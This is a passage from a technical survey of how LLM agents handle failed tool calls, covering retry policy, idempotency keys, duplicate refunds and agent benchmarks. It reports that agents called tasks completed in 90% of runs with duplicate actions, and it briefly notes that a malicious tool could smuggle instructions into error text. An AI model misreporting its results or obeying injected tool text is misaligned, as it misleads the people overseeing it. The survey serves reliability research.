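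The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The model that corrected the queries received the database's schema with either kind of feedback. The schema lists the valid node types, relationships and properties, so much of what the richer advice could add was already in the prompt. In the text games, a model that received only the location and the bad value still had to guess what would be acceptable. I think this difference explains most of the gap, though nobody has tested the two kinds of feedback with and without such a list in the same task. The refund agent is more like the model in the text games. If the prompt doesn't include the amount paid, and the tool refuses $100 without stating the $80 limit, the agent may guess $95 and then $90.

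Prokopiou and colleagues conclude that detecting the failure and sending it back matters more than how well the message explains it. Their data only partly support this, because they did not test a retry without error text and so cannot show how much the raw error contributed. Their system recovered 91.7% of queries that failed at first, but only in the sense that the new query returned something. The exact-match rate of about 20% is a better guide to how many corrections were right.

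### Who the text appears to come from

Moving an error from a tool message to a user turn also changes its role, the label that marks each message as coming from the user, a tool, the system or the model itself. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of role in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work, then put the identical claim in a user message, a tool result or a block labelled as memory in a system message. Models explicitly rejected the claim more often when it appeared outside their own reasoning, by 23 to 93 percentage points, with a significant gain in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject.

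The tool role gave the least predictable results. In arithmetic it raised the rate by 73 points for Phi-4 but only 3 points for Llama-3.3-70B. Putting the claim in the memory block instead raised the rate for Llama-3.3-70B by 87 points. Llama-3.3-70B can still act on tool messages, since it stopped after 95% of the unrecoverable errors that Woo and colleagues left in one. The best role also depends on the purpose. The memory block in the system role led in seven of Chen and colleagues' 12 combinations, but an engineering report on coding agents, cited by Woo and colleagues, found in early trials that reminders worked worse in the system role than in the user role.

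Chen and colleagues measured whether a model names the mistake. Final answers hardly changed, because the models often recalculated correctly without mentioning it. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about what a model will point out than about what it will do next.

Giving tool output a more prominent role also creates a security risk. C3 copies the error text into the user's turn, so a malicious tool could use an error message to insert instructions that carry the user's authority. Woo and colleagues point out this risk but did not test it. Chen and colleagues found that models adopted a false claim from the memory block in 3.3% of cases by default, but in 70% after a one-sentence instruction to trust the memory without checking it.

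### When the failed call invites a repeat

C3 keeps the failed call in view, and for very small models that can be a mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on calls that were almost right, for example with a required argument missing. For a failed call *a*, its error message *o* and the conversation before it *C*, Gumaan defined the "corrective gain" as

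```
G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o)
```

G is positive when recording a failed call makes the model less likely to write that call again. On average, G was negative for all six models, meaning that recording the failure made them more likely to repeat the call. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the failure was recorded to 0.54 afterward.

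To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the harness had received the call. Most of the rise remained, and the presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. A longer message that named the correct argument made no measurable difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. The bare text "[attempt 1 failed]" worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from the description.

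Gumaan also let one model, with 0.5 billion parameters, work freely on 24 tasks. With the usual record, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier ones. This fell to 16% when a description replaced the call, and rose to 80% when the harness deleted the failure and restarted from a clean conversation. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text, so an identical conversation produced an identical call. Some randomness would reduce this effect. Fewer repeats did not lead to more completed tasks, partly because the model often wrote prose where the harness expected a call.

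The 80% figure changes how to interpret the jump from 0.06 to 0.54. In the probability test, Gumaan chose failing calls that the models would hardly ever have written unprompted, so the record introduced errors they were otherwise unlikely to make. When the models made their own mistakes, they repeated them less often with the record than without it. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) later found the same split in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. Recording a failed move made a model more likely to play it if it would not have done so anyway, and less likely if it was about to play it, although with greedy decoding the models still repeated 38% of the moves they had been about to play. On average, recording failed moves clearly backfired in only four of the study's eight models, and it had the opposite effect in Llama-3.2-1B.

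Size seems to matter too. Woo and colleagues calculated average corrective gains of +0.45 and +0.52 per token (a word or piece of a word) for their own, larger models. The record usually made the failed call less likely, but made it more likely in about 12% of cases. Their scenarios differ from Gumaan's, so the change of sign may not be due to size alone. Training may also contribute. In the one model family that Gumaan followed through its stages of training, the effect Gumaan found was present in the base model, and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, removed most of it.

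Deleting the failed call is therefore better advice for a model with half a billion parameters than for one with 70 billion. Whether the advice fits also depends on the task. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) compared error feedback with fresh starts for a model that writes lists of rules. Feedback provided nearly all the gain on random grids, but fresh starts provided most of it on another group of problems.

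Neither Gumaan nor Woo and colleagues tested a current frontier model, so a developer who uses one has to measure these effects again. With any model, telling the agent that a retry "is expected to succeed", which worked well for transient errors, is safe only where a second call can do no harm. Woo and colleagues used read-only tools in their controlled scenarios. After a timeout on `issue_refund`, the same message could lead the agent to refund a customer who may already have the money.

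## When to repeat a failed call

An agent should repeat a call only if the failure may clear by itself and a second call can do no harm. A retry policy has to test for both conditions before each repeat:

```
key = a new random value, stored with the intended action
for k = 0, 1, 2:
    call the tool with the same arguments and the same key
    if the call succeeded:          return the result
    if the failure is permanent:    hand over
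    if a repeat could act twice:    hand over
    if k < 2:                       wait
hand over
```

Handing over means ending the retry loop and passing the error to the model or a person. Either can then revise the call, re-plan or escalate.

To tell whether a failure is permanent, the caller has to classify the error. AWS's *Retry behavior*, a guide to the retry code in Amazon's cloud libraries, distinguishes three classes. The libraries repeat a call soon after a transient error, such as a dropped connection. They wait longer after a throttling error, which means that the client has sent too many requests. They return all other errors, such as denied access or an invalid argument, to the caller without retrying. The libraries check the error's name before its HTTP status. For example, status 400 normally means a faulty request, but the libraries still repeat the call if the name is `RequestTimeout`.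 A tool that passes on only the status number would therefore leave out information the agent needs to decide whether to retry.

Repeating a call can perform the action twice if the tool has a side effect, the service does not recognise repeated requests, and the error does not show whether the first call took effect. So `issue_refund` is unsafe to repeat after a timeout, but the agent can repeat it after a rate-limit refusal because the service rejected the request before acting on it. AWS's published sequence does not include this test. According to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* in the Amazon Builders' Library, Amazon's general view is that calls with side effects are unsafe to retry unless the service makes them idempotent.

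### How long to wait and how often to try

The usual waiting time grows with each failure and includes a random element:

```
wait = random(0, min(cap, base × 2^k))
```

Here k is 0 before the first repeat, 1 before the next, and so on. The doubling is called exponential backoff, and it gives an overloaded service time to recover. The random choice is called jitter. If a thousand clients get an error at the same moment, jitter spreads their first repeats over the next 50 milliseconds. Without it, they would all repeat the call 50 milliseconds later and could overload the service again.

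AWS's 2026 retry settings, which developers still have to switch on, use a base delay of 50 milliseconds for transient errors and one second for throttling. They cap the delay at 20 seconds and allow three attempts in total. Two repeats after throttling therefore add 1.5 seconds on average.

AWS has its own version of HTTP's `Retry-After` header. Its libraries wait at least as long as the backoff formula requires, and at most five seconds longer, whatever the header says. If a service specifies a 30-second wait after a first transient error, the library retries after about five seconds. That limit suits a web page with a user waiting, but a refund agent can usually wait the full 30 seconds.

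If each try fails independently with probability q, then n tries succeed with probability

```
P(success) = 1 − qⁿ
```

If each try fails with probability q = 0.5, one try succeeds 50% of the time, two tries 75% and three tries 87.5%. For a permanent failure q is 1, and no number of tries helps. An agent often faces a mixture of the two. Suppose 40% of the failing calls are permanent and the rest have q = 0.5 on each new try. Three tries then rescue 52.5% of the calls, and even a hundred could not rescue more than 60%, so a low cap on tries loses few calls that more tries would have rescued.

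The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently, which isn't true of quick repeats. With AWS's settings, the two waits after a transient error add up to at most 150 milliseconds, so all three attempts will usually fail in a 30-second outage. Longer waits make the attempts more independent, and in an outage they help more than extra attempts do.

### When retries multiply

Several layers of software may each retry a failed call. If the payment library, the tool's server and the harness each try three times, one request from the model can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the payment service. In a five-layer example from the Amazon Builders' Library, the load on a failing database can grow 243-fold. Amazon usually retries at a single point, though retrying at the top can waste work that lower layers have already done. Temporal, whose software runs long-lived workflows, applies the same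 rule to calls to the model. In its example for Google's agent framework, Temporal tells developers to disable the model library's own retries so that one policy controls all retries.

When many calls fail at once, the total number of repeats can be large even if each call has a cap. A circuit breaker limits the total by stopping all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold, and typically lets a trial call through after a pause. Amazon found that breakers can delay recovery, and that they are hard to test because they switch the system into a different mode. It prefers a retry budget. In AWS's version, a client starts with 500 tokens and uses 14 for each repeat after a transient error. It gets those 14 back if the repeat succeeds, and gains one token for each call that succeeds at the first attempt. During a complete outage, the client can make about 35 repeats before the AWS libraries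 return errors immediately.

AWS says the retry budget starts to drain when about 22% of requests fail. That figure fits attempts that fail independently. If the same requests fail on all three attempts, each uses 28 tokens, and the budget starts to drain when about one request in 29 (3.4%) fails.

An open circuit breaker also shows that the call was not sent. If it blocked `issue_refund`, the harness can report to the agent that the call moved no money.

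### A refund whose reply is lost

If the call to refund $80 times out, the request may never have arrived, the service may have paid but the reply was lost, or the request may still be in a queue and due to pay in 90 seconds. The table shows how much the customer ends up with in each case. It assumes that `list_refunds` shows each refund as soon as it completes, and that the service compares a new refund only with the price paid, not with earlier refunds.

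| The agent's response | Request never arrived | Paid, reply lost | Still in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on | $0 | $80 | $80 |
| Repeat blindly | $80 | $160 | $160 |
| Read back, repeat if there is no refund | $80 | $80 | $160 |
| Repeat with the same idempotency key | $80 | $80 | $80 |

For the last row, the harness creates a key when the agent decides on the refund and sends it with every attempt. The service records the key and pays at most one refund for it. Some services offer similar protection without a key by refusing to refund more than the original payment. This prevents a duplicate full refund, but not a duplicate $20 refund for a scratched lid, because two of those still total less than the price.

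*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested the read-back by putting a wrapper around each tool. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper waits and runs a verifier, a read-only check that a developer wrote for that tool. The verifier returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper repeats the call only if the result is false. The wrapper also attaches an idempotency key.

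The agent, which ran on Gemini Flash-Lite, had two simulated tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed reads, partial writes and conflicts at three levels. At the highest level, a timeout had a probability of 35%. Each combination of task, level and method ran 25 times, which makes 300 runs, with at most one retry per call. The figures are the percentage of runs with a duplicate action:

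| Fault level | Customer, baseline | Customer, wrapper | Invoice, baseline | Invoice, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Medium | 44 | 16 | 52 | 16 |
| High | 72 | 20 | 76 | 20 |

At the high level, the wrapper also raised task success from 64% to 100% for the customer task and from 96% to 100% for the invoice task. But the baseline prompt told the agent to repeat failed calls without checking and to leave out keys, so the experiment doesn't show how much the wrapper would help an agent with ordinary instructions. Mansoor and colleagues call the fall in duplicates significant in every setting, but their figures for the customer task narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold at the low and medium levels (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622). A run of the customer task could also count as a success despite a duplicate, because the formal test checks the account's status and activation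 time but not the number of messages.

A separate run on the customer task compared three versions of the agent:

| Version | Task success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking accounts for the whole gain here, and retrying seems to have made things slightly worse. One possible reason is that the published algorithm never reads the reply to the last permitted retry. With a cap of one, the wrapper reports a failure even if the retry worked. If the actual code does the same, the model may have called the tool again after a success. A harness can avoid this by reading the state once more before it reports failure.

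### Why a read-back can miss the first call

A read-back fails if the first request is still on its way, as the third row of the refund table shows. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proves that no better check can solve this. Suppose a write that has a side effect and accepts no key times out at time t₀, and a read shows only what had happened λ seconds earlier. Li compares a case where the request is lost for good with one where it takes effect at t₀ + δ.

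Suppose the agent always completes the job within a time T in the world where the request is lost. It can only do this by repeating the call no later than t₀ + T. In the other world, where the request is merely slow, no read shows its effect until t₀ + δ + λ. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has seen the same things in both worlds when it repeats the call, so it repeats it in both, and the customer gets $160 in the world where the first request was slow.

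Without a key, the agent has two options. It can give up the guarantee of finishing and escalate, or, if the service documents a maximum processing time Δ, it can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ before it reads. With a maximum of two minutes and a lag of five seconds, the refund agent would have to wait 125 seconds. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

### How often current models act twice

Li measured this with LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services for posts, payments, tickets, email, databases and software deployments. LIMBO injects twelve kinds of fault and grades each run against a ledger of everything that took effect, so a duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it. The experiments covered 25,930 runs with nine models from five providers. Because the models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the results are much better evidence about current agents than experiments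 on small open models.

The main comparison used a simple harness. Li left GPT-4.1 out of the pooled results because it completed only part of the design. The figures are the percentage of runs with a duplicate:

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, but the write took effect | 0.5 | 18 |
| Server error (500), but the write took effect | 8 | 47 |
| Timeout, and the write takes effect 90 seconds later | 56 | 70–71 |
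| Network delivers the request twice, tool reports success | 74 | 75 |

The frontier models handle a lost reply well because they nearly always read back the state before retrying. The same habit causes duplicates when the request is still in flight. GPT-6 Astra duplicated the write in 25% of those runs and Grok 4.7 in 72%. The models hardly differ under double delivery because they get no error to react to. The 74% mainly reflects how many of the benchmark's writes accept no idempotency key, so it doesn't estimate how often agents duplicate writes in practice.

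Li also calculated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the tool's contract, meaning whether a write accepts a key and how soon a read shows the write. When an immediate read could show whether the write had gone through, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. When it couldn't, the model accounted for 8% and the contract for 81%. The harness made little difference. Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI produced duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, compared with 26% for the simple harness with the same models.

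Agents that waited before repeating a slow write did no better than those that didn't. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a service whose reads lag behind its writes, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the error, without allowing for the delay in the write itself. For example, if an email leaves 90 seconds late and the Sent folder lags by two minutes, the email appears in the folder after 210 seconds. The agent checks after about 120 seconds, finds nothing and sends the email again.

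A misleading way to check whether a write took effect can be worse than none. When agents had no read-back, they duplicated the write in 13% of the runs in which it had taken effect or was about to, compared with 28% when the read-back was up to date and 31% when it lagged. Without a read-back, frontier agents escalated in 87% of cases to a simulated operator, who told them what had happened. The 13% therefore depends on an operator who knows what happened and answers within 15 minutes. It also comes from a single social platform, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks.

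Better evidence against lagging reads comes from cases where the write took effect but the reply was lost, and the agent read back before any retry. Agents created duplicates in 13.4% of these cases when reads lagged and in 0.8% when reads were up to date. Telling the agent about the lag helps. When Li removed all statements about it from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%.

Li got the strongest result by changing the tools so that every write that was unsafe to repeat accepted an idempotency key, and changed nothing else. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for slow writes and from 74% to 7% for double delivery. Li added this experiment after preregistering the study, so it is exploratory, but the effect is large and has an obvious mechanism.

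Waiting is a good substitute for keys only if the delay has a short, known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before reading back got exactly one effect in 99% of runs, compared with 91% for agents using keys. Li then drew the delays at random from 40 seconds to two hours. Waiting an hour before reading back succeeded in only 84% of runs and took an average of 50 simulated minutes per run, while keys succeeded in 92% and took under a minute. Real delays may follow a different distribution, which would change these percentages.

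### What makes a key work

Every attempt at one intended action must use the same key. In Li's runs with slow writes, none of the 432 repeats that reused the original key produced a duplicate, while 68% of the 56 repeats whose first attempt had no key did. In two other cases the agent made up a new key for the repeat, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both repeats produced duplicates. The harness should therefore create the key and replace any different key that the model supplies on a repeat.

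Deriving the key from the request is riskier than storing a random one. Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. If the harness recomputes such a key after the block ends, the repeated call gets a new key and can pay again. Two separate $20 refunds owed to a customer on the same order may also get the same key, in which case the customer receives only one.

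Services also differ in how they treat keys. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a common web standard, which was still a draft in October 2026. Under the draft, a server should answer with status 422 if a client reuses a key for a request with different content, and with 409 if the original request is still in progress. From a 409, an agent can learn that the first request arrived and that it should wait, which it can't learn from a read-back. If the agent revises a call, for example by changing a refund from $100 to $80, it is making a new request and needs a new key to avoid a 422.

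For now, each tool's developer has to follow the payment provider's own rules. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a service that saves the first reply for each key and sends it again for every repeat, even if that reply was a 500 error. To try again after such an error, the agent needs a new key, which it should use only after establishing that the first attempt moved no money. Li's proof that keys suffice covers an agent that repeats a call with the same key until the service acknowledges the action. With a saved error, that acknowledgement never comes, so the number of repeats still needs a cap.

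Keys also expire. In the first version of its interface, Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours, and it then treats a repeat as a new request. Chargebee, a billing service, recognises repeats for only 30 minutes. If the refund agent escalates on Friday evening and someone approves a retry on Monday, the old key won't prevent a duplicate refund. But by then a slow request has almost certainly finished, so a read-back is enough to show whether the refund went through.

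### Retry handlers in agent frameworks

Current frameworks differ in whether code or the model repeats a failed call. LangChain's retry component does it in code, without telling the model. By default it repeats a failed tool call twice, after about one second and then two, with random jitter of up to 25% either way. If the call still fails, the component passes the error to the model or, if the developer prefers, stops the agent. By default it retries after any exception it can't classify, which would normally include a timeout from the shop's payment library. If all three calls to `issue_refund` paid the customer but their replies were lost, the customer would have $240 before the model received any error. Developers can prevent this by limiting the component to named tools, here `get_order` and `list_refunds`. The web client for LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring service, is more cautious.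 By default it doesn't repeat POST requests, which web services normally use to create things.

Li tested a similar handler that silently repeated calls up to three times after timeouts, server errors and rate limits. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The frontier models would have caught most of the lost replies, but the handler repeated the call before any error reached them.

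When a tool fails, Google's *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK* (Agent Development Kit) gives the model structured guidance and leaves it to correct and repeat the call. The plugin counts failures for each tool and, after three retries by default, raises an exception unless the developer has turned that off. Having the model correct the call suits invalid arguments better than outages, when the call may already be correct and changing it can only make it worse. The plugin can also check for errors inside replies that count as successes, if a developer writes the test.

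In Agno, another framework, the tool itself determines whether the model tries again. According to Agno's *Exceptions & Retries*, a tool can raise `RetryAgentRun` to send the model instructions for another attempt, or `StopAgentRun` to end the loop. A retry request can mislead the model, as in Agno's own example, where a shopping-list tool adds an item and then raises `RetryAgentRun` because the list needs at least three items. The model should add something different, and the message includes the current list to help it do so, but if it simply repeats the call, it will add the same item twice.

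Other calls that the model requested in the same round can still run after `StopAgentRun`, and Agno records the run as "COMPLETED". A shop that uses `StopAgentRun` to block a suspicious refund has to record why it blocked the refund somewhere else.

Most of the retry policy belongs in code. Counting attempts, timing the waits and reusing the same idempotency key require no judgement, and a program does them the same way every time. Code should also block a repeat of a write whose outcome is unknown if the service doesn't accept idempotency keys and there is no reliable way to read back the result. The model is more useful after the retry loop passes it the failure, when it may need to interpret an unfamiliar message, correct an argument or find another way to reach the goal.

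Developers who add code to prevent duplicate calls should be careful not to overstate to the model what that code can do. Li tested a guard that attached idempotency keys where tools accepted them, checked before repeating calls, and told the model that it would do so. The weakest of the four models tested improved, with its rate of exactly-once success rising from 59% to 76%. But with GPT-6 Sol, duplicates from slow writes rose from 50% to 71%. The model escalated in 12% of these cases without the guard but only 3% with it, relying instead on a check that could not detect a request still in progress.

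The code also has to include calls with unknown outcomes in the final report. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. If the harness keeps its own list of these calls, it can add order 1042 to the report regardless of what the model writes. Someone at the shop can then check the payment account before the customer gets a second $80.

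## When to change the call or the plan

If repeating a call can't help, the agent has to change something. The change can be as small as editing one argument or as large as giving up the goal. Larger changes discard more finished work and add more calls that can fail, so the agent should make the smallest change that the tool's report justifies.

| Change | Signal that justifies it | In the refund shop |
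|---|---|---|
| Correct an argument | The error identifies the bad argument and a valid value | The service refuses $100 because the customer paid $80, so the agent requests $80 |
| Use an equivalent tool | The tool has failed for good and another gives the same result | `get_order` no longer exists, but `search_orders` returns the same record |
| Repair the rest of the plan | A later step is impossible, but the finished steps still hold | The customer's card account is closed, so the agent keeps the order record, asks for bank details and sends a transfer |
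| Make a new plan | An assumption behind the whole plan is false | The record shows that a marketplace took the payment, so the agent files a claim there |
| Report that the goal is out of reach | No permitted route is left | The order is too old for a refund, so the agent tells the customer that no money has moved and passes the case to a person |

The agent doesn't have to try these in order. If the shop's rules forbid the refund, the agent may not use a second tool that would pay it anyway, and should go straight to the last row.

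Two tools are equivalent only if they satisfy the same postcondition. A tool that issues an $80 voucher is not equivalent to one that refunds $80, even if both accept the same arguments. Switching tools can be riskier than retrying. Suppose `issue_refund` times out and the agent sends the $80 by bank transfer instead. If the card refund went through, the customer has $160, and an idempotency key can't prevent this because the two services don't share their records. The agent should switch only after confirming that the first call moved no money and no longer can.

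### Finding another route in ToolMaze

ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail*, tests whether agents make the right change. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, 100 for each of four structures:

- C1 is a single chain of tools with no alternatives.
- C2 is a chain in which at least one step has a direct substitute, such as a second weather service.
- C3 has a step that the agent can complete through either of two different sequences of tools.
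- C4 combines several such choices in a longer task, with 11 calls on average instead of five to seven.

Each task appears once without a fault and once with each of the four kinds of fault (loud or silent, transient or permanent), which makes 2,000 test cases. A transient fault affects only the first call to a tool. In C2 and C3, the fault hits whichever alternative the agent tries first and leaves the others working, so switching can always succeed. In C1, a permanent fault leaves no way to complete the task, and the agent passes if it stops and reports the failure.

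The benchmark has three measures:

```
success rate  = tasks passed / all tasks
recovery rate = runs with a valid recovery / runs that met the fault
recovery cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed / calls made), or 1 if the task failed
```

Nine models attempted the tasks, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that warned them about failing tools. The figures are success rates in percent, and the last two columns average the four kinds of fault:

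| Model | No fault | Faults, ordinary prompt | Faults, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71 | 26 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70 | 31 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 22 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 31 | 41 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 27 | 34 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 42 | 17 | 22 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 19 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42 | 17 | 19 |

The benchmark's overall score combines success, recovery and cost. Gemini came first with the warning (53.0) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without it (36.3), while MiniMax-M2.7 came last both times (27.5 and 25.0). But the cost measure makes weak models look better, because a run that never reaches the fault is given a cost of 0. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B failed all 100 C3 tasks with a permanent silent fault, yet its average cost was 0.73 instead of 1. This helps explain why MiniMax ranks below the Qwen models even though it passed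 more tasks with the ordinary prompt.

Task structure matters a great deal. The next table gives success rates after a loud permanent fault, with the ordinary prompt first and the warning second:

| Model | C1: stop | C2: use a substitute | C3: use another sequence | C4: several choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 → 39 | 68 → 75 | 38 → 41 | 28 → 32 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3 → 16 | 67 → 69 | 28 → 33 | 32 → 30 |
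| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 → 21 | 55 → 70 | 23 → 35 | 24 → 32 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro does well when it can use a direct substitute, passing 74% of C2 tasks without a fault and 68% with one. In C3, where it has to replace a whole sequence, its success rate falls from 74% to 38%. With the ordinary prompt, all three models almost never stop when they should.

The warning raised the overall scores of the six open-weight models by only one to nine points, but raised those of the three proprietary models by 14 to 21. It also included an instruction to check whether data made sense, a note that other combinations of tools might work, and a request for a clear report if none did. The ordinary prompt included an instruction to complete every sub-task and no mention of stopping. Gemini's rise from 9% to 60% in C1 after loud permanent faults may therefore mostly show that it stops when the prompt allows it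 to.

Permission to stop can also do harm. With the warning, GPT-5.5's recovery rate after loud permanent faults in C3 fell from 11% to 5%, although another route was open. After loud transient faults in C3, where a single retry would have worked, its success rate fell from 74% to 64%. It probably gave up too early. A prompt for the refund agent should therefore list the routes it must rule out before it reports failure.

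Larger models recover from faults better, but only slightly. Across the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a success rate 17.9 points higher on tasks without faults, but a recovery rate only 4.9 points higher. With only six models from four developers, this trend is rough. Silent faults keep the recovery rate low for all six models, because a model can't recover from a fault it doesn't notice. ToolMaze also doesn't test the refund agent's worst case, where a retry after a timeout repeats an action that already went through, because its harness returns the prepared error without running the tool.

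### Locating the failed branch

An agent that makes several calls at once must also work out which ones failed and which later steps depend on those. If the refund agent requests `get_order` and `list_refunds` together and only `list_refunds` times out, it should keep the order record, repeat `list_refunds`, and hold back `issue_refund`, which needs both results. Repeating both calls would waste one, and issuing the refund without the list could pay the customer twice.

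*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests models on this problem with 10,626 cases. The model receives the latest tool results and a partly executed plan, given as a graph where an arrow from one call to another means that the second needs the first one's result. It has to write a diagnosis and return an updated graph. The cases cover 14 types of error, including wrong arguments, timeouts, redundant calls and missing dependencies. The error comes from the previous round at Level 1, while at Level 2 it has spread through several rounds or occurs alongside other errors.

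Guan and colleagues score the graph's structure, the diagnosis and the re-planning separately, with five criteria each. For re-planning, the model should change only what is necessary, fix related faults as well as the visible one, keep to the original goal, add no pointless steps and finish in few rounds. The last criterion is the number of rounds in the best solution divided by the number the agent took, up to a maximum of 1, or 0 if it failed. These are Level 2 results for four of the models, in percent:

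| Model | Diagnosis | Re-planning | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 42 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 54 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71 | 57 | 93 |
| GPT-5 nano | 52 | 23 | 89 |

Across all models and both levels, task success ranges from 89% to 95%, but re-planning scores range from only 23% to 58%. Most agents therefore reach the goal, but often with unnecessary changes or extra rounds. In a simulation this only wastes time, but in the refund shop an unnecessary call to `issue_refund` costs $80. GPT-5.2 had the best diagnosis score of any model but a mediocre re-planning score, so a good diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good repair.

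Errors in the plan are harder to diagnose than errors in a call. At Level 1, GPT-4o mini's diagnosis score was 57% for a wrong argument, 35% for a wrong dependency and 32% for a redundant call. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 84%, 73% and 69% on the same three errors. This is probably because a bad argument often produces an error message, whereas a redundant call can return a good result.

### Recognising that no path remains

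If a benchmark injects faults at random, an agent that retries everything may pass by luck, and an agent that makes a sensible choice may still fail. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing in advance what can still work in each of three scenarios. In the first, the original tool remains usable, so a retry can succeed. In the second, the harness blocks one tool for the whole task, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In the third, the harness blocks every route, and the agent should stop and escalate. Each call to an unblocked tool also has a 40% chance of failing or returning corrupted data, up to a limit on faults per task.

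The team tested seven models on ten groups of tasks from customer service and function calling. Faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group, by up to 46.7 percentage points. On one set of 114 retail tasks, MiniMax-M2.5's success rate fell from 65% to 56% and Qwen3-4B's from 56% to 16%. The 40% fault rate was a deliberate stress test, so losses with ordinary tools should be much smaller.

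The third scenario appears only in training, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly. *Bench2Robust* therefore can't show whether a model recognises that no path remains, and ToolMaze's C1 tasks are better evidence of that. In both benchmarks, a loud fault means that the call did not run, so neither can show whether an agent would repeat a call that ran despite timing out.

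### One repair or many

The agent also needs a limit on how often it may re-plan. Enabe (2026), in *Profile-Then-Reason*, allows one repair. A language model first writes the whole workflow, along with its assumptions, its weak points and rules for small adjustments. Ordinary code then runs the workflow, including any retries. A verifier, also ordinary code, scores the record of the run:

```
trust = max(0, 1 − a·failed − b·empty − c·thin − d·adjusted − e·diagnostic)
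```

The first four terms count failed steps, empty results, results with little content and adjustments made along the way. The last is an additional diagnostic penalty, and the letters are weights. If trust falls below a threshold, or a step fails in a way the rules can't handle, the model gets one chance to change the workflow. After the second run it has to write its answer, with caveats if trust is still low. It therefore makes two or three model calls per task, however long the workflow is. The number of tool calls also has an upper limit:

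```
tool calls ≤ (L + L′) × (1 + R)
```

L and L′ are the lengths of the original and repaired workflows, and R is the number of retries per step. If the original and repaired refund workflows each have three steps, and each step allows one retry, the agent makes at most 12 tool calls.

This verifier checks the form of the results, not their content, so it would trust a refund of $8 as much as the correct refund of $80. The repaired workflow also has to leave out any payment that already succeeded, or the second run will repeat it. Enabe's tests couldn't reveal repeated payments because the only tools were Wikipedia search and lookup.

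The tests compared this design with ReAct, in which the model chooses its next step after every result, for up to eight rounds in these tests. Four models each answered 50 questions from each of six datasets, with one attempt per question. Profile-Then-Reason had more exact matches in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. It led by an average of 29 points on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, but trailed by 13 points on HotPotQA, where the second search often depends on a name found in the first. The NQ-Open lead is less certain than the HotPotQA deficit because ReAct scored zero on NQ-Open with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that many of its answers were right but in the wrong form for an exact match. Enabe also injected no faults, so the results compare planning ahead with planning step by step and barely test the repair.

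*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allows several repairs. A planner writes the steps, a router fills in the arguments, and a verifier checks each result for task completion, consistent arguments, valid execution and compliance with constraints. If a result fails, the planner writes a new plan from a prompt that includes the verifier's structured diagnosis. For the closed card, the diagnosis could be that the order record is valid, the refund was refused, and any new plan needs another way to pay.

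Qwen3-8B filled every role. The team varied the maximum number of new plans on ToolBench, a large collection of tasks with real web services, and NESTFUL, in which each call needs the output of earlier ones:

| New plans allowed | ToolBench, tasks passed (%) | NESTFUL, whole sequence correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6 | 15 |
| 1 | 51.4 | 27 |
| 2 | 65.9 | 42 |
| 3 | 75.1 | 44 |
| 5 | 75.3 | 44 |

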